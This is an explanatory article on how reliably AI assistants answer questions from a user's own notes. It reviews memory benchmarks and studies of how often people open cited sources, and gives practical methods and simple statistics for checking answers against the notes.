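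The other parts of MemFail cover facts that hold only under a condition, preferences that exist side by side, and chains of linked facts. For each fact an answer needs, a judge model decides whether the software failed to save it, lost a detail when summarising it, or failed to retrieve it, or whether the model misused it. In the original text of one case, a man called Thorne builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The saved version kept the hobby and a link to motivation but lost the number. When the researchers asked whether he would start one at 5 out of 10, the model replied "Probably not" and added that he might do a small related task, but the right answer was a plain no.

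No product did best on every part of the test, and using a stronger model to write the memories improved results only a little. Garg and colleagues also tried storing the original text without summaries, which is closer to how most note-taking products work. This approach did best on facts with conditions, where the exact wording matters, and worst on linked facts and lists of preferences, where the search has to find several entries.

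Models can also fill a gap in someone's history with a likely guess. *ColaBench* (October 2026), a test of personal assistants, describes a question about access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Two systems answered that part correctly, but then stated that the user took opioids when assessing the user's own risk. One of them had a saved summary that mentioned only "prescription pain medicine", which may not be an opioid. A grounded answer would have explained the risk for someone who takes opioids without assuming that the user does.

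### How close are these tests to a person's real notes?

| Test | Material | Questions without an answer | What it checks besides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoCamp | Real people's files, merged into three users | None | Which files the system returned |
| EnronQA | Real work emails from 150 inboxes | None | Each question has a known source email, so testers can score the search |
| MyPCBench | Records of one fictional person | None | The agent's actions, including which programs it opened |
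| LongMemEval | Chats with an assistant | Yes | Whether the system recalls the relevant chats |
| HaluMem | Generated chats of 20 invented users | 828, plus 769 with a false premise | What the software saved and updated |
| MemFail | Generated texts about invented people | About half of the questions in one of five sets | Whether the software saved and retrieved each needed fact |

The two tests with real material have no unanswerable questions, which appear only in tests that use generated or conversational material. None of the tests' main scores measures whether citations are correct. HippoCamp comes closest, but an agent could return the right 40-page file and still cite the wrong page. The tests also depend on judge models, which make mistakes, although comparing an answer with a reference is easier than deciding whether a long document supports it.

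Other tests cover part of what is missing. *According to Me* (2026) uses a person's photos, emails and videos. It tells models to reply "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, and to identify the exact items when a question asks for a list. A test in *The EpisTwin* (2026) includes entries from a notes app, but all 71 of its items are synthetic.

*Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) tests whether a model can find the answer most likely to be true when the records may be wrong. The model gets an invented person's plans, journal, measurements and activity-tracker data, which can disagree. For example, the journal might record an hour's run on a day when the tracker shows ten minutes. An answer based on the journal would be supported by a record but probably false. Most of the other tests would mark it correct because they treat the stored material as true.

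Even HippoCamp leaves out much of what makes personal notes difficult. The researchers chose people whose files supported important facts in more than one place, whereas the price of 520 appears only in Note B. When they merged several people's files, they removed items that contradicted each other. They also kept only questions that an outsider could understand and answer from the files. These choices make the grading fair, but they exclude notes that only their author can interpret.

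No test yet uses one person's unedited notes and the questions that person would really ask, including those the notes can't answer. Hattori used one person's real chat history, but with generated questions, and tested only the search. A test with real notes and questions would have to check each answer, its citations and, where possible, the facts behind the notes. It would also show how often people ask about things they never wrote down, which affects how much it matters if a product guesses.

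## Do people check the cited sources, and does checking help?

Reading the cited note would expose many of the errors described so far, such as Ana's 90 being presented as the user's own payment. So how well citations protect people depends on how often they read the sources and how often they then notice an error. Researchers have measured both, but with public facts instead of people's own notes.

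### What people say about checking

Most people say they check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said "always".

In the same month, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used an AI chatbot at least monthly. Only 14 said they always verified its answers, and 39 said they never did.

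The figure was much higher in a June 2026 poll on the technology site Android Authority, where 69% of the 365 voters chose "I trust it but always double-check the facts" (Sood, 2026, *After the latest NotebookLM update, I'm rethinking how much I trust AI*). The other options were to trust AI fully, to be sceptical of everything it produces, or not to use it for research. The poll is very weak evidence of how often people check, because readers chose whether to vote and anyone with moderate trust had to claim that they always check.

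Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents skipped checking because the task was unimportant or because checking defeated the purpose of a quick answer. Others had stopped over time. "At first I would check the results of AI," one wrote, explaining that long use had made them more trusting. The first few times Sood asked NotebookLM about her own psychology thesis, she also checked the answers against the text, paragraph by paragraph, and they were consistently right.

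A record of correct answers is a sensible reason to check less, but a short record is weak evidence about rare errors. If 5% of a product's answers are wrong, there is still about a 60% chance that the first ten will all be right (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60).

About 11% of respondents said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this misses errors that are hard to spot. The answer "You agreed to pay 480" would not look suspicious, because Marek did once quote that price.

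### How often people open the sources

People check sources much less in experiments than the surveys might suggest. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choice in March 2024 and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Hovering over a citation showed its web address, and the researchers counted each hover as a check.

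People checked the citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). This count is generous because it treats seeing a link's web address as checking, even though the address doesn't show whether the page supports the answer. But the participants had little reason to check, because nothing depended on the answers.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The task gave the students a reason to check the references, though the researchers didn't mention references to them. ChatGPT had the highest rates of checking, with students hovering over about 22% of references and clicking about 12%. Yet satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references the researchers had rated as less accurate.

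They suggest that the students relied on how plausible an answer seemed. Twelve students are too few to compare the systems, and the students weren't wrong to be satisfied with an answer that was right. They may also have already known a little about some topics, such as why leaves change colour in autumn.

A larger experiment produced a similar rate. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Every question came with a prepared response from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Four of the eight responses included three links each. The researchers told participants they could click the links but asked them not to search the web themselves.

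People clicked on at least one link in 318 of 1,232 cases (26%), and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on any. People were about as likely to click when Theta was wrong (154 of 616 cases) as when it was right (164 of 616).

### How unopened citations affect trust

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. To test whether the content of the citations mattered, the researchers gave some participants random citations taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

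Ding and colleagues report in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the direct comparison in the main text covers only random citations that people had checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference could be due to chance. An irrelevant citation may therefore make an answer seem more trustworthy until someone looks at it, but there were too few checks to be sure. The study also found that people who checked citations trusted the answers less, though they may have checked because they already had doubts.

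Links also made people more confident in wrong answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. About two-thirds of those answers were wrong.

In the October 2026 paper that includes the survey of 1,000 chatbot users, Warren and colleagues also tested "factuality indicators", signs meant to help people judge whether an answer is true. They showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had a label for high or low confidence, a confidence percentage or source icons, and others had no indicator.

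People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63, although one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day and another gave five times the usual starting dose of a drug. People who saw a high-confidence indicator gave an average rating of 3.77, and those who saw a low-confidence indicator gave 3.62. The researchers assigned these indicators regardless of whether the answer was right, yet the indicators affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

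The different kinds of indicator had only small effects on trust, and these disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Participants saw screenshots and couldn't open the sources, so the experiment measured first impressions, not checking. In separate interviews with eight AI users, one person took high confidence to mean the system had already verified its answer: "So I wouldn't need to do that". A confidence label could therefore discourage people from checking, even though it is meant to guide them.

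### What checking achieves

Before the experiment with Theta, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Each person worked through three questions twice, the second time with suggested follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources. In 11 cases people gave the right answer although ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those they had checked sources. For example, one participant at first accepted ChatGPT's wrong answer about the size of a Go board, then found the error by checking sources.

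In 4 of the 30 cases where people checked the sources, their final answer still matched ChatGPT's error. In 7 others, they corrected an error. There was probably no error to find in the rest, so checking failed in about 4 of the 11 cases where ChatGPT was wrong. These numbers are too small for a reliable rate, but they suggest that a person can look at the sources and still miss the mistake.

In the larger experiment, people who clicked on a link also did better when Theta was wrong. They answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. Across all questions with links, those who clicked spent about twice as long, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. But people chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

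The effect of providing links is better established, because the researchers decided at random which responses included them. When Theta was wrong, links raised people's accuracy from 21.8% to 31.8% if it gave no explanation, and from 17.2% to 23.1% if it gave one. Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong.

Even people who clicked the links did worse than chance, partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. The linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant, but readers still had to find the right sentence on a web page, which is much harder than checking a two-line note.

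People can also catch some errors without opening a source. For example, one of Theta's responses included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When a wrong explanation contradicted itself like this, 30.3% of people answered correctly, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. So it's worth reading the whole answer carefully, though most people still missed the contradiction.

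The kind of evidence also matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another three paragraphs that a keyword search had matched to the answer, and the third a language model's explanation of the answer. The researchers excluded people who mostly didn't open the evidence, so the study measures the effect of checking but not how often people do it.

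| Evidence | Average time per correct judgment | Answers judged correctly | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 40% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Accepting a right answer adds equally to both percentages. Catching a wrong answer adds only to the share judged correctly, and missing one adds only to the share accepted. If people catch a share *c* of the wrong answers, and 30% of all answers are wrong, then

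share judged correctly − share accepted = 0.3*c* − 0.3(1 − *c*) = 0.3(2*c* − 1).

For the full article, 0.857 − 0.715 = 0.142, which gives *c* = 0.74.

Overall accuracy did not differ reliably among the three groups, but people who read explanations missed more than half of the errors. They did well overall only because they accepted nearly all the right answers, which made up most of the test. They also reported more trust in the AI system that produced the answers.

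The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. A more neutral explanation might do less harm. But a user who asks a chatbot why its answer is right is making much the same request, and may get an equally persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

The three paragraphs worked about as well as the full article and took less time. But people with only the paragraphs wrongly rejected more right answers, about 16% compared with 9%, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes lacked the supporting detail. For answers that listed or summarised several points, accuracy was highest with the full article, though its lead over the paragraphs could be due to chance.

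This kind of search has another weakness for personal notes. Irons and colleagues matched the paragraphs to the wording of the answer. For the answer "You agreed to pay 480 for the valve", their method would find Note A, which contains both "480" and "valve". The user would see a passage that seems to support the answer and might never see Note B, which gives the agreed price.

### Links and passages on the same screen

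People look at evidence much more often when they can read it beside the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. Each claim came with two boxes that opened to show a passage of evidence.

Sixty-four percent of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. The closest comparison in the experiment with Theta is the 15% of people (45 of 308) who clicked on at least one link every time they had the chance.

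| Study | What the researchers asked people to do | Where the evidence was | How often people looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Ask any question and rate their trust | Behind a citation that showed a web address | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Judge whether answers were accurate | In each chatbot's usual references | Below 25% on every system |
| Kim and colleagues | Find the right answer | On linked web pages | 26% of answers |
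| Warren and colleagues, fact-checking | Decide whether to use the AI's verdict | In two boxes on the same screen | 64% of people opened everything |

The task instructions probably explain some of the difference. Most people who ask a chatbot a question do not think of themselves as fact-checkers, but the fact-checking participants had to imagine that they were about to publish a verdict, and they chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. They were also told that the evidence was reasonably reliable.

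But instructions probably don't explain all of it. Ouyang and Narechania's students also had to judge accuracy, and Kim and colleagues' participants had to find the right answer, yet both groups mostly ignored the sources. In early trials of the fact-checking study, people read the passages and paid little attention to the AI. To draw attention away from the evidence, the researchers asked participants whether to use the AI's verdict instead of whether each claim was true, and added a five-minute limit, but most participants still opened everything.

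Warren and colleagues suggest that convenience explains much of the difference, because nobody had to leave the page. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in their questions, participants and amount of evidence. To measure the effect of convenience, researchers would have to give people the same task and sources, showing links to some and the passages on screen to others.

Opening the evidence did not prevent mistakes. Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. Those who saw no written explanation were more likely to open every passage (83%, versus 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations), but they used wrong verdicts about as often as the other groups did. The explanations quoted or summarised parts of the evidence, so people who opened fewer passages may still have read the important lines.

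Checking therefore has to be both frequent and effective. Suppose people catch 80% of the errors in the answers they check, roughly the rate with three paragraphs, and are no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. They would catch 8% of all errors by checking one answer in ten, and 53% by checking two in three. Making evidence easier to reach could help more than making each check slightly better.

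The people Warren and colleagues interviewed for the October paper preferred excerpts to bare links because an excerpt shows which part of a source the answer relies on. One of them said she would probably skip a link if she was in a rush. Hovering over a citation revealed only a web address in Ding and colleagues' experiment, but in Gemini Notebook it already reveals the quoted text. Showing the quoted text probably leads to more checking, but none of these studies tested it with people's own notes.

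### Does it help to know the notes?

None of the experiments above asked people to check answers about their own notes. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study of people checking AI answers about documents they had written. So it is an open question whether people who wrote the notes catch more errors than strangers do.

In one individual account, *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April to summarise a paper he had published with a colleague in 2018. According to the summary, which also gave the wrong year, the paper had proved that poetry improves memory by 27%. The study analysed poems written in community workshops and did not measure memory.

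Illingworth writes that he caught the error only because the paper was his. One case doesn't show how often authors notice such errors, and authors can't report the ones they miss. He also doesn't say whether he gave Claude the paper's text. If he gave only the title, Claude invented the finding without having the source, which is a different failure from misreading a note.

The supposed author could also easily reject the invented finding because it described a kind of research he hadn't done. People probably have a similar advantage in spotting errors about who did something or what kind of thing happened. The owner of the files in HippoCamp would know that the pet's health routine was not their own. A note's author can also fill in what the note leaves out. "It will be 520, said yes" means little to a stranger, but the person who made the call may immediately remember the valve.

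Exact figures and dates are harder, because people often ask about them when they have forgotten them. Someone who half-remembers the calls may find 480 just as familiar as the 520 they agreed to.

People can also be less likely to check when they know the subject. One respondent to Kelley and colleagues' survey said they always checked when unsure, but might not when they knew the subject well enough to judge the answer. That may work for general knowledge, but people who do this with their own notes are relying on the memory that the notes were supposed to replace.

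The usual ways of checking don't work well for private facts either. The chatbot users in Warren and colleagues' survey most often verified an answer by looking for more information online. A web search might give the typical price of a valve, but it can't show what Marek charged this user. To check that, the user has to open the notes, find the invoice or ask Marek.

A wrong answer might change what the user remembers. Someone who reads "You agreed to pay 480" and doesn't open Note B could later recall agreeing to 480, and that memory would seem to confirm the answer. The experiments described here can't show whether this happens, because they recorded people's judgments during a single session and didn't test memory later.

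To test this directly, researchers could ask people to keep notes for several months, then give them answers about those notes, some with planted errors. Other participants, who hadn't written the notes, would check the same answers against them. The researchers could then compare how often each group opened the notes and caught the errors. A few weeks later, they could ask the note-writers what they remembered.

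## How can a user check an answer, and a system, against the notes?

### Checking one answer

Suppose the model answers the valve question with "You agreed to pay Marek 480 for the boiler valve, including fitting. It has a two-year warranty." It cites Note A for the first sentence and the later note, "Marek thinks the warranty is usually two years", for the second. A thorough check has five steps.

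1. Split the answer into claims. This one contains at least five: the deal was with Marek, you agreed to it, the price was 480, the price includes fitting, and the warranty lasts two years. Someone who reads the first sentence as a single claim may look for the number and overlook "including fitting".
2. Open each cited note and read around the passage, including the title, the date and the lines before and after it. Note A mentions Marek, the valve and 480, but not fitting.
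3. Compare the person, the date, the amount, any "not" or "unless", and the degree of certainty. Note A records that Marek "quotes" a price, which isn't an agreement, and two years is only what Marek "thinks" is usual.
4. Search the notes by keyword, without the model, for later or contrary notes. "Marek" brings up Note B, with the agreed price of 520, and "fitting" brings up "Price doesn't include fitting".
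5. For an important fact, go back to the original record, such as Marek's invoice, an email or a recording of the call.

If you opened only the cited note, you would probably accept 480, because Note A is about the right man and valve and contains the number. The evidence against 480 is in Note B, which the answer doesn't cite. A careful reader might notice the word "quotes" and realise that Note A doesn't prove an agreement, but still wouldn't know the price. If the answer had been "Marek's price for the valve is 480", Note A would have supported it completely.

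The keyword search works only if you choose the right word. Searching for "valve" would miss Note B, so searching for the person's name is safer. You can also search for the figure in the answer, which would find a line such as "480 was without tax". It can also help to skim the notes from the next few weeks. Even then, a search can miss misspelt names, scanned pages and voice memos.

An answer such as "Your notes do not mention a warranty" has no citation to open, so checking it starts with the keyword search. Checking an answer that gives a count starts the same way.

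| Step | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | None by itself, but it exposes added details such as "including fitting" | Everything, unless you then check each claim |
| Open the cited note and read around it | A citation to the wrong note; a detail that the note doesn't contain | A new price in a later note |
| Compare the details | Ana's payment reported as yours; a quote reported as an agreement; a guess reported as a fact | A new price in a later note; a mistake in the note itself |
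| Search by keyword | The change from 480 to 520; entries missing from a count | Notes that use other words; events that nobody wrote down |
| Consult the original record | A misheard or mistyped price | A change made after the date of the record |

### Testing the system on your own notes

Checking one answer gives a user little evidence about whether the next will be right. A user can estimate how often a product makes mistakes on their notes by asking it questions they can already answer. The table shows hypothetical results for 40 questions, ten of each kind.

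| Kind of question | Example | Right response | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | "What did Ana pay for her boiler service?" | 90 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| No answer in the notes | "When does the valve's warranty end?" | The notes don't record it | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| A later note corrects an earlier one | "What did I agree to pay for the valve?" | 520 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Similar names | "What does Marek the piano teacher charge?" | His fee, not the plumber's price | 10 | 0 | 0 |

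A user can record correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. This product gave 27 correct answers, but 9 of its 11 abstentions were also the right response. If it had invented an answer to all ten questions in the second row, it would still have had 27 correct answers. The user can also mark whether the cited note supports each answer.

You can test the system with questions about your notes, writing down the right answer and the note it comes from before you ask. It is better to pick the notes at random, because the ones you remember are probably clearer than the rest. Copying a note's words makes the search too easy, so it helps to word each question as you might a year later, when you have forgotten them. Starting a new chat for each question prevents the model from using an earlier answer. The list of questions and answers needs to stay out of the collection, or the search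 may find it instead of the notes.

For the second row, a user can run a keyword search to make sure that the answers are absent from the notes. *I Added a Verify Layer to My Local RAG to Catch Hallucinations* describes an assistant that Kang built to answer questions about three of Kang's own research papers. Kang wrote some false claims to test it, then searched the papers and found that three of the claims used terms that the papers did contain.

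Mark each answer against your own list, whether or not it has a citation. In the August test of commercial products, Do Rosario and colleagues found that 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and that Google's search had attached passages to all of its wrong answers. (These figures leave out the questions that the documents couldn't answer.)

### What a small test can show

Two wrong answers in 40 is an error rate of 5%, but the true rate could be much lower or higher. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Wilson's formula works well for small tests. For *x* errors in *n* questions, with *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the interval is

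[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For two errors in 40 questions, the interval is (0.098 ± 0.083)/1.096, or 1.4% to 16.5%. The product might give a wrong answer as rarely as once in 70 questions or as often as once in six.

The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives −1.8% to 11.8%, although an error rate can't be negative. If the test finds no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the product could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's formula or a Bayesian interval. SciPy, a free Python library, can calculate both.

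When a test of *n* questions finds no errors, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit of 3/*n* on the true error rate. If that rate is *e*, the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A system that makes no errors on 30 questions could therefore still have an error rate of about 10%. You would need about 300 questions without an error to lower the limit to 1%.

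The results for each kind of question are even less certain. The product made no mistakes on the ten questions about similar names, but a product that gets 26% of such questions wrong would have a 5% chance of doing as well. (The rule of three gives 30%, a rougher estimate for so few questions.) A test this small can't rule out a serious weakness, though it can expose one.

The formulas also assume that the questions are independent. Bowyer and colleagues point out that answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. If all ten questions about corrections concerned Marek's calls, one unclear note could cause wrong answers to most of them, so it's better to use a different note for each question. The overall rate also depends on the mix of questions. Half of this test's questions involve corrections or missing answers, which may be a larger share than in an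 ordinary week.

A user can repeat the test with the same questions after the product's model or settings change. Some results will differ by chance. In tests by do Rosario and colleagues, roughly 1% to 3% of outcomes changed between runs of the same products with the same settings, which would be about one question in 40.

Comparing the two runs question by question can show changes that cancel out in the totals. If three results changed, all three would get worse by luck one time in eight, assuming each was equally likely to improve or worsen. If six changed, all six would get worse by luck one time in 64, so seeing that is fairly good evidence that the product has got worse on your notes.

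### Asking for exact quotations

You can ask the model to quote the words in your notes that support each claim, then paste each quotation into the search box of your notes app. The search shows whether the words are there, without relying on a model's judgment.

Models don't always copy accurately. *SEER* (2025) tested models on picking out the parts of a text that express emotion. It measured how often the words they returned did not appear in the text, ignoring capitals and punctuation. For three small models, the rate was 12% to 16% with a basic prompt. For the models tested with highlighting prompts, it was 5% or less. Larger models probably copy more accurately, but Hagar and colleagues found made-up quotations among the errors in commercial products in 2025.

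An exact search also catches changes that a reader would miss. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) altered quotations in excerpts from US court briefs by replacing one or two words with synonyms, such as changing "falls within" to "resides within". A GPT-5 agent with access to a legal database caught 95.2% of the altered quotations. A plain text search would catch all of them if it had the full text of each case.

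Software can check web links in a similar way. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents probably never existed. When they gave three models a tool for testing links, fewer than 1% of the links in the final answers were confirmed dead. Like a search for a quotation, the tool doesn't test whether the source supports the claim.

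### Using a second model as a checker

You can also give the answer and the notes to another model and ask which claims the notes don't support. This sends private notes to another company unless the second model runs on your own computer.

Researchers have tested such checkers on other material. Liu and colleagues planted errors such as false citations and misstated rulings in half of their excerpts from court briefs. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) used real answers that people had labelled, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, as the checker. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports on a checker that judges individual claims.

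| Checker | Material | Errors caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent (Liu and colleagues) | Planted errors in court briefs | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 (Liu and colleagues) | Planted errors in court briefs | 62.8% | 76.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Chen and colleagues) | Answers from short web passages | 85.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Chen and colleagues) | Answers from longer, more varied texts | 82.1% | 60.1% |
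| Claim checker (*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations*) | Claims in RAG answers | 85.8% | 40.1% |

The rows are not a ranking of the checkers. Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn in *Mycelium* that scores from different hallucination tests are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in what they count as an error and in whether they score claims or whole answers. Still, most of these checkers caught more than four in five errors, but in three of the five rows most flags were false alarms.

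A flag is therefore a reason to open the note rather than discard the claim, because sometimes the checker just didn't have the right passage. In Liu and colleagues' test, 132 genuine citations were missing from the free database that the agents searched. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged only 25%, partly because it looked for other sources. Kang's checker also flagged true claims when the search had not retrieved the supporting passages.

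Checkers may do better on short texts, which most notes are. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked summaries of about 50 or 60 words against short news articles and were right 86% to 89% of the time. In one of the two collections, 81.6% of the summaries had no hallucination, so the models did only modestly better than a checker that passed everything. In the other, about half the summaries contained hallucinations, so the scores of 86% and 88% are better evidence of skill.

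Some apparent false alarms may also be real errors that the first human labellers missed. Two people reviewed the cases where both models disagreed with the original label, and they sided with the models 71% of the time in one collection and 87% in the other. But they had read the models' reasons, which may have influenced them.

Chen and colleagues' checker also did worse on longer texts. Its F1 score, which combines the last two columns of the table, fell from 0.71 on texts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on texts over 5,000. It's probably better to give a checker the few relevant notes than a whole notebook.

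A different model is usually a better choice for checking an answer than the one that wrote it. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, every model tested was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even though the models weren't told whose answers they were checking.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, written by Claude Opus 4.6 and then planted with 150 errors. Two reviews by Opus in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus and one by a different model found 56.7%, which still left more than two in five undetected. This mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A cheaper outside model,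 Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than Opus.

Checking with the same model can still help because, according to *VeriHarness* (2026), the model can concentrate on a particular claim and look it up again in the sources. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught 58.2% of the errors without search tools and 84.4% as an agent with them. Whichever model you use, it is worth also giving it the notes from your own keyword search.

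Kang describes an error that a checker is likely to miss. Kang asked how well a statistical model had scored on a "held-out test set", meaning data set aside for a final test. The assistant answered 0.804, and the checker passed the answer because that number was in the retrieved passages. But there was no held-out test set. The score came from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly split the same data into parts for training and testing. Kang first thought the number was invented. After finding it with a text search, Kang thought the answer was right, and saw the mistake only after reading the surrounding text.

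The answer "You agreed to pay 480" also attaches a real number to the wrong event. In a later trial, the model that wrote Kang's answers caught neither of two such errors, and a larger model from another company caught one. Two errors are far too few to measure how well either model catches them.

### Asking again in other words

Rewording a question can help because it changes what the search finds. "What did I agree to pay for the valve?" will tend to find notes about valves, while "What did Marek and I settle on?" is more likely to find Note B.

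*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measured how rewording a question changes the search results, using six sets of public questions. A model wrote several versions of each question with the same meaning, and the search returned five passages for each version. The overlap between two results (the number of shared passages divided by the number of distinct passages across both) averaged 27% to 52%. Two results of five passages each overlap by 25% if they share two passages and by 43% if they share three.

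The answers came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Two answers to the same question agreed 48% to 78% of the time, as measured by a judge model, depending on the question set. When the researchers gave the model the same passages for every version of a question, agreement rose to between 68% and 89%. Different search results therefore caused part of the disagreement, and the model's sensitivity to wording caused some of the rest.

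If two answers differ, the user can open the notes that each one cites. A difference doesn't show which answer is wrong, and both may be right if they cover different points. Chen and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT, a method that generates several answers and flags those that are inconsistent. On answers from short web passages, it caught more than 90% of the hallucinations, but only 21% of the answers it flagged contained one. Their published figures imply that about 18% of all the answers contained a hallucination, so flagging every answer would have been right almost as often.

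Agreement between repeated answers is weak evidence too, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models answer public questions from memory, then generated 15 more answers to each question they got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. A method that looks for disagreement did about as badly as guessing on these errors, and sometimes worse. Larger models made fewer errors that varied from answer to answer, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models did.

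A second model might not repeat the error. In a comparison by Tan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to some questions, and Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them. This is less reassuring for personal notes, because the models in that comparison worked without a search. Two models that receive the same incomplete search results may both answer 480.

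### How much checking is worthwhile?

How much to check depends on the consequences of a mistake. If an answer has a chance *e* of being wrong, a check catches a share *c* of the errors, and acting on a wrong answer causes a loss *L*, the check prevents a loss of *e* × *c* × *L* on average. It's worth doing if that is more than the value of the time it takes.

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong and a check catches 80% of the errors. If a wrong answer leads you to set aside 480 for Marek and he asks for 520, you are 40 short. The check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 40 = 1.6 on average, which might justify a quick search for "Marek" but not an hour going through old emails. If you are about to pay 2,000 for a repair that a warranty might cover, the same check saves 80. The test with two errors in 40 is consistent with an error rate as high as 16.5%, and at that rate the check saves 264.

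The value of *c* depends on both the error and the check. Opening the citation is enough if you only want to find a half-remembered note, but it does little to verify answers about the latest version of something, a total, or whether something ever happened. For those, it's better to go straight to the keyword search. For the dose of a medicine, it's safer to check the label or ask a pharmacist, even if the answer matches your notes.
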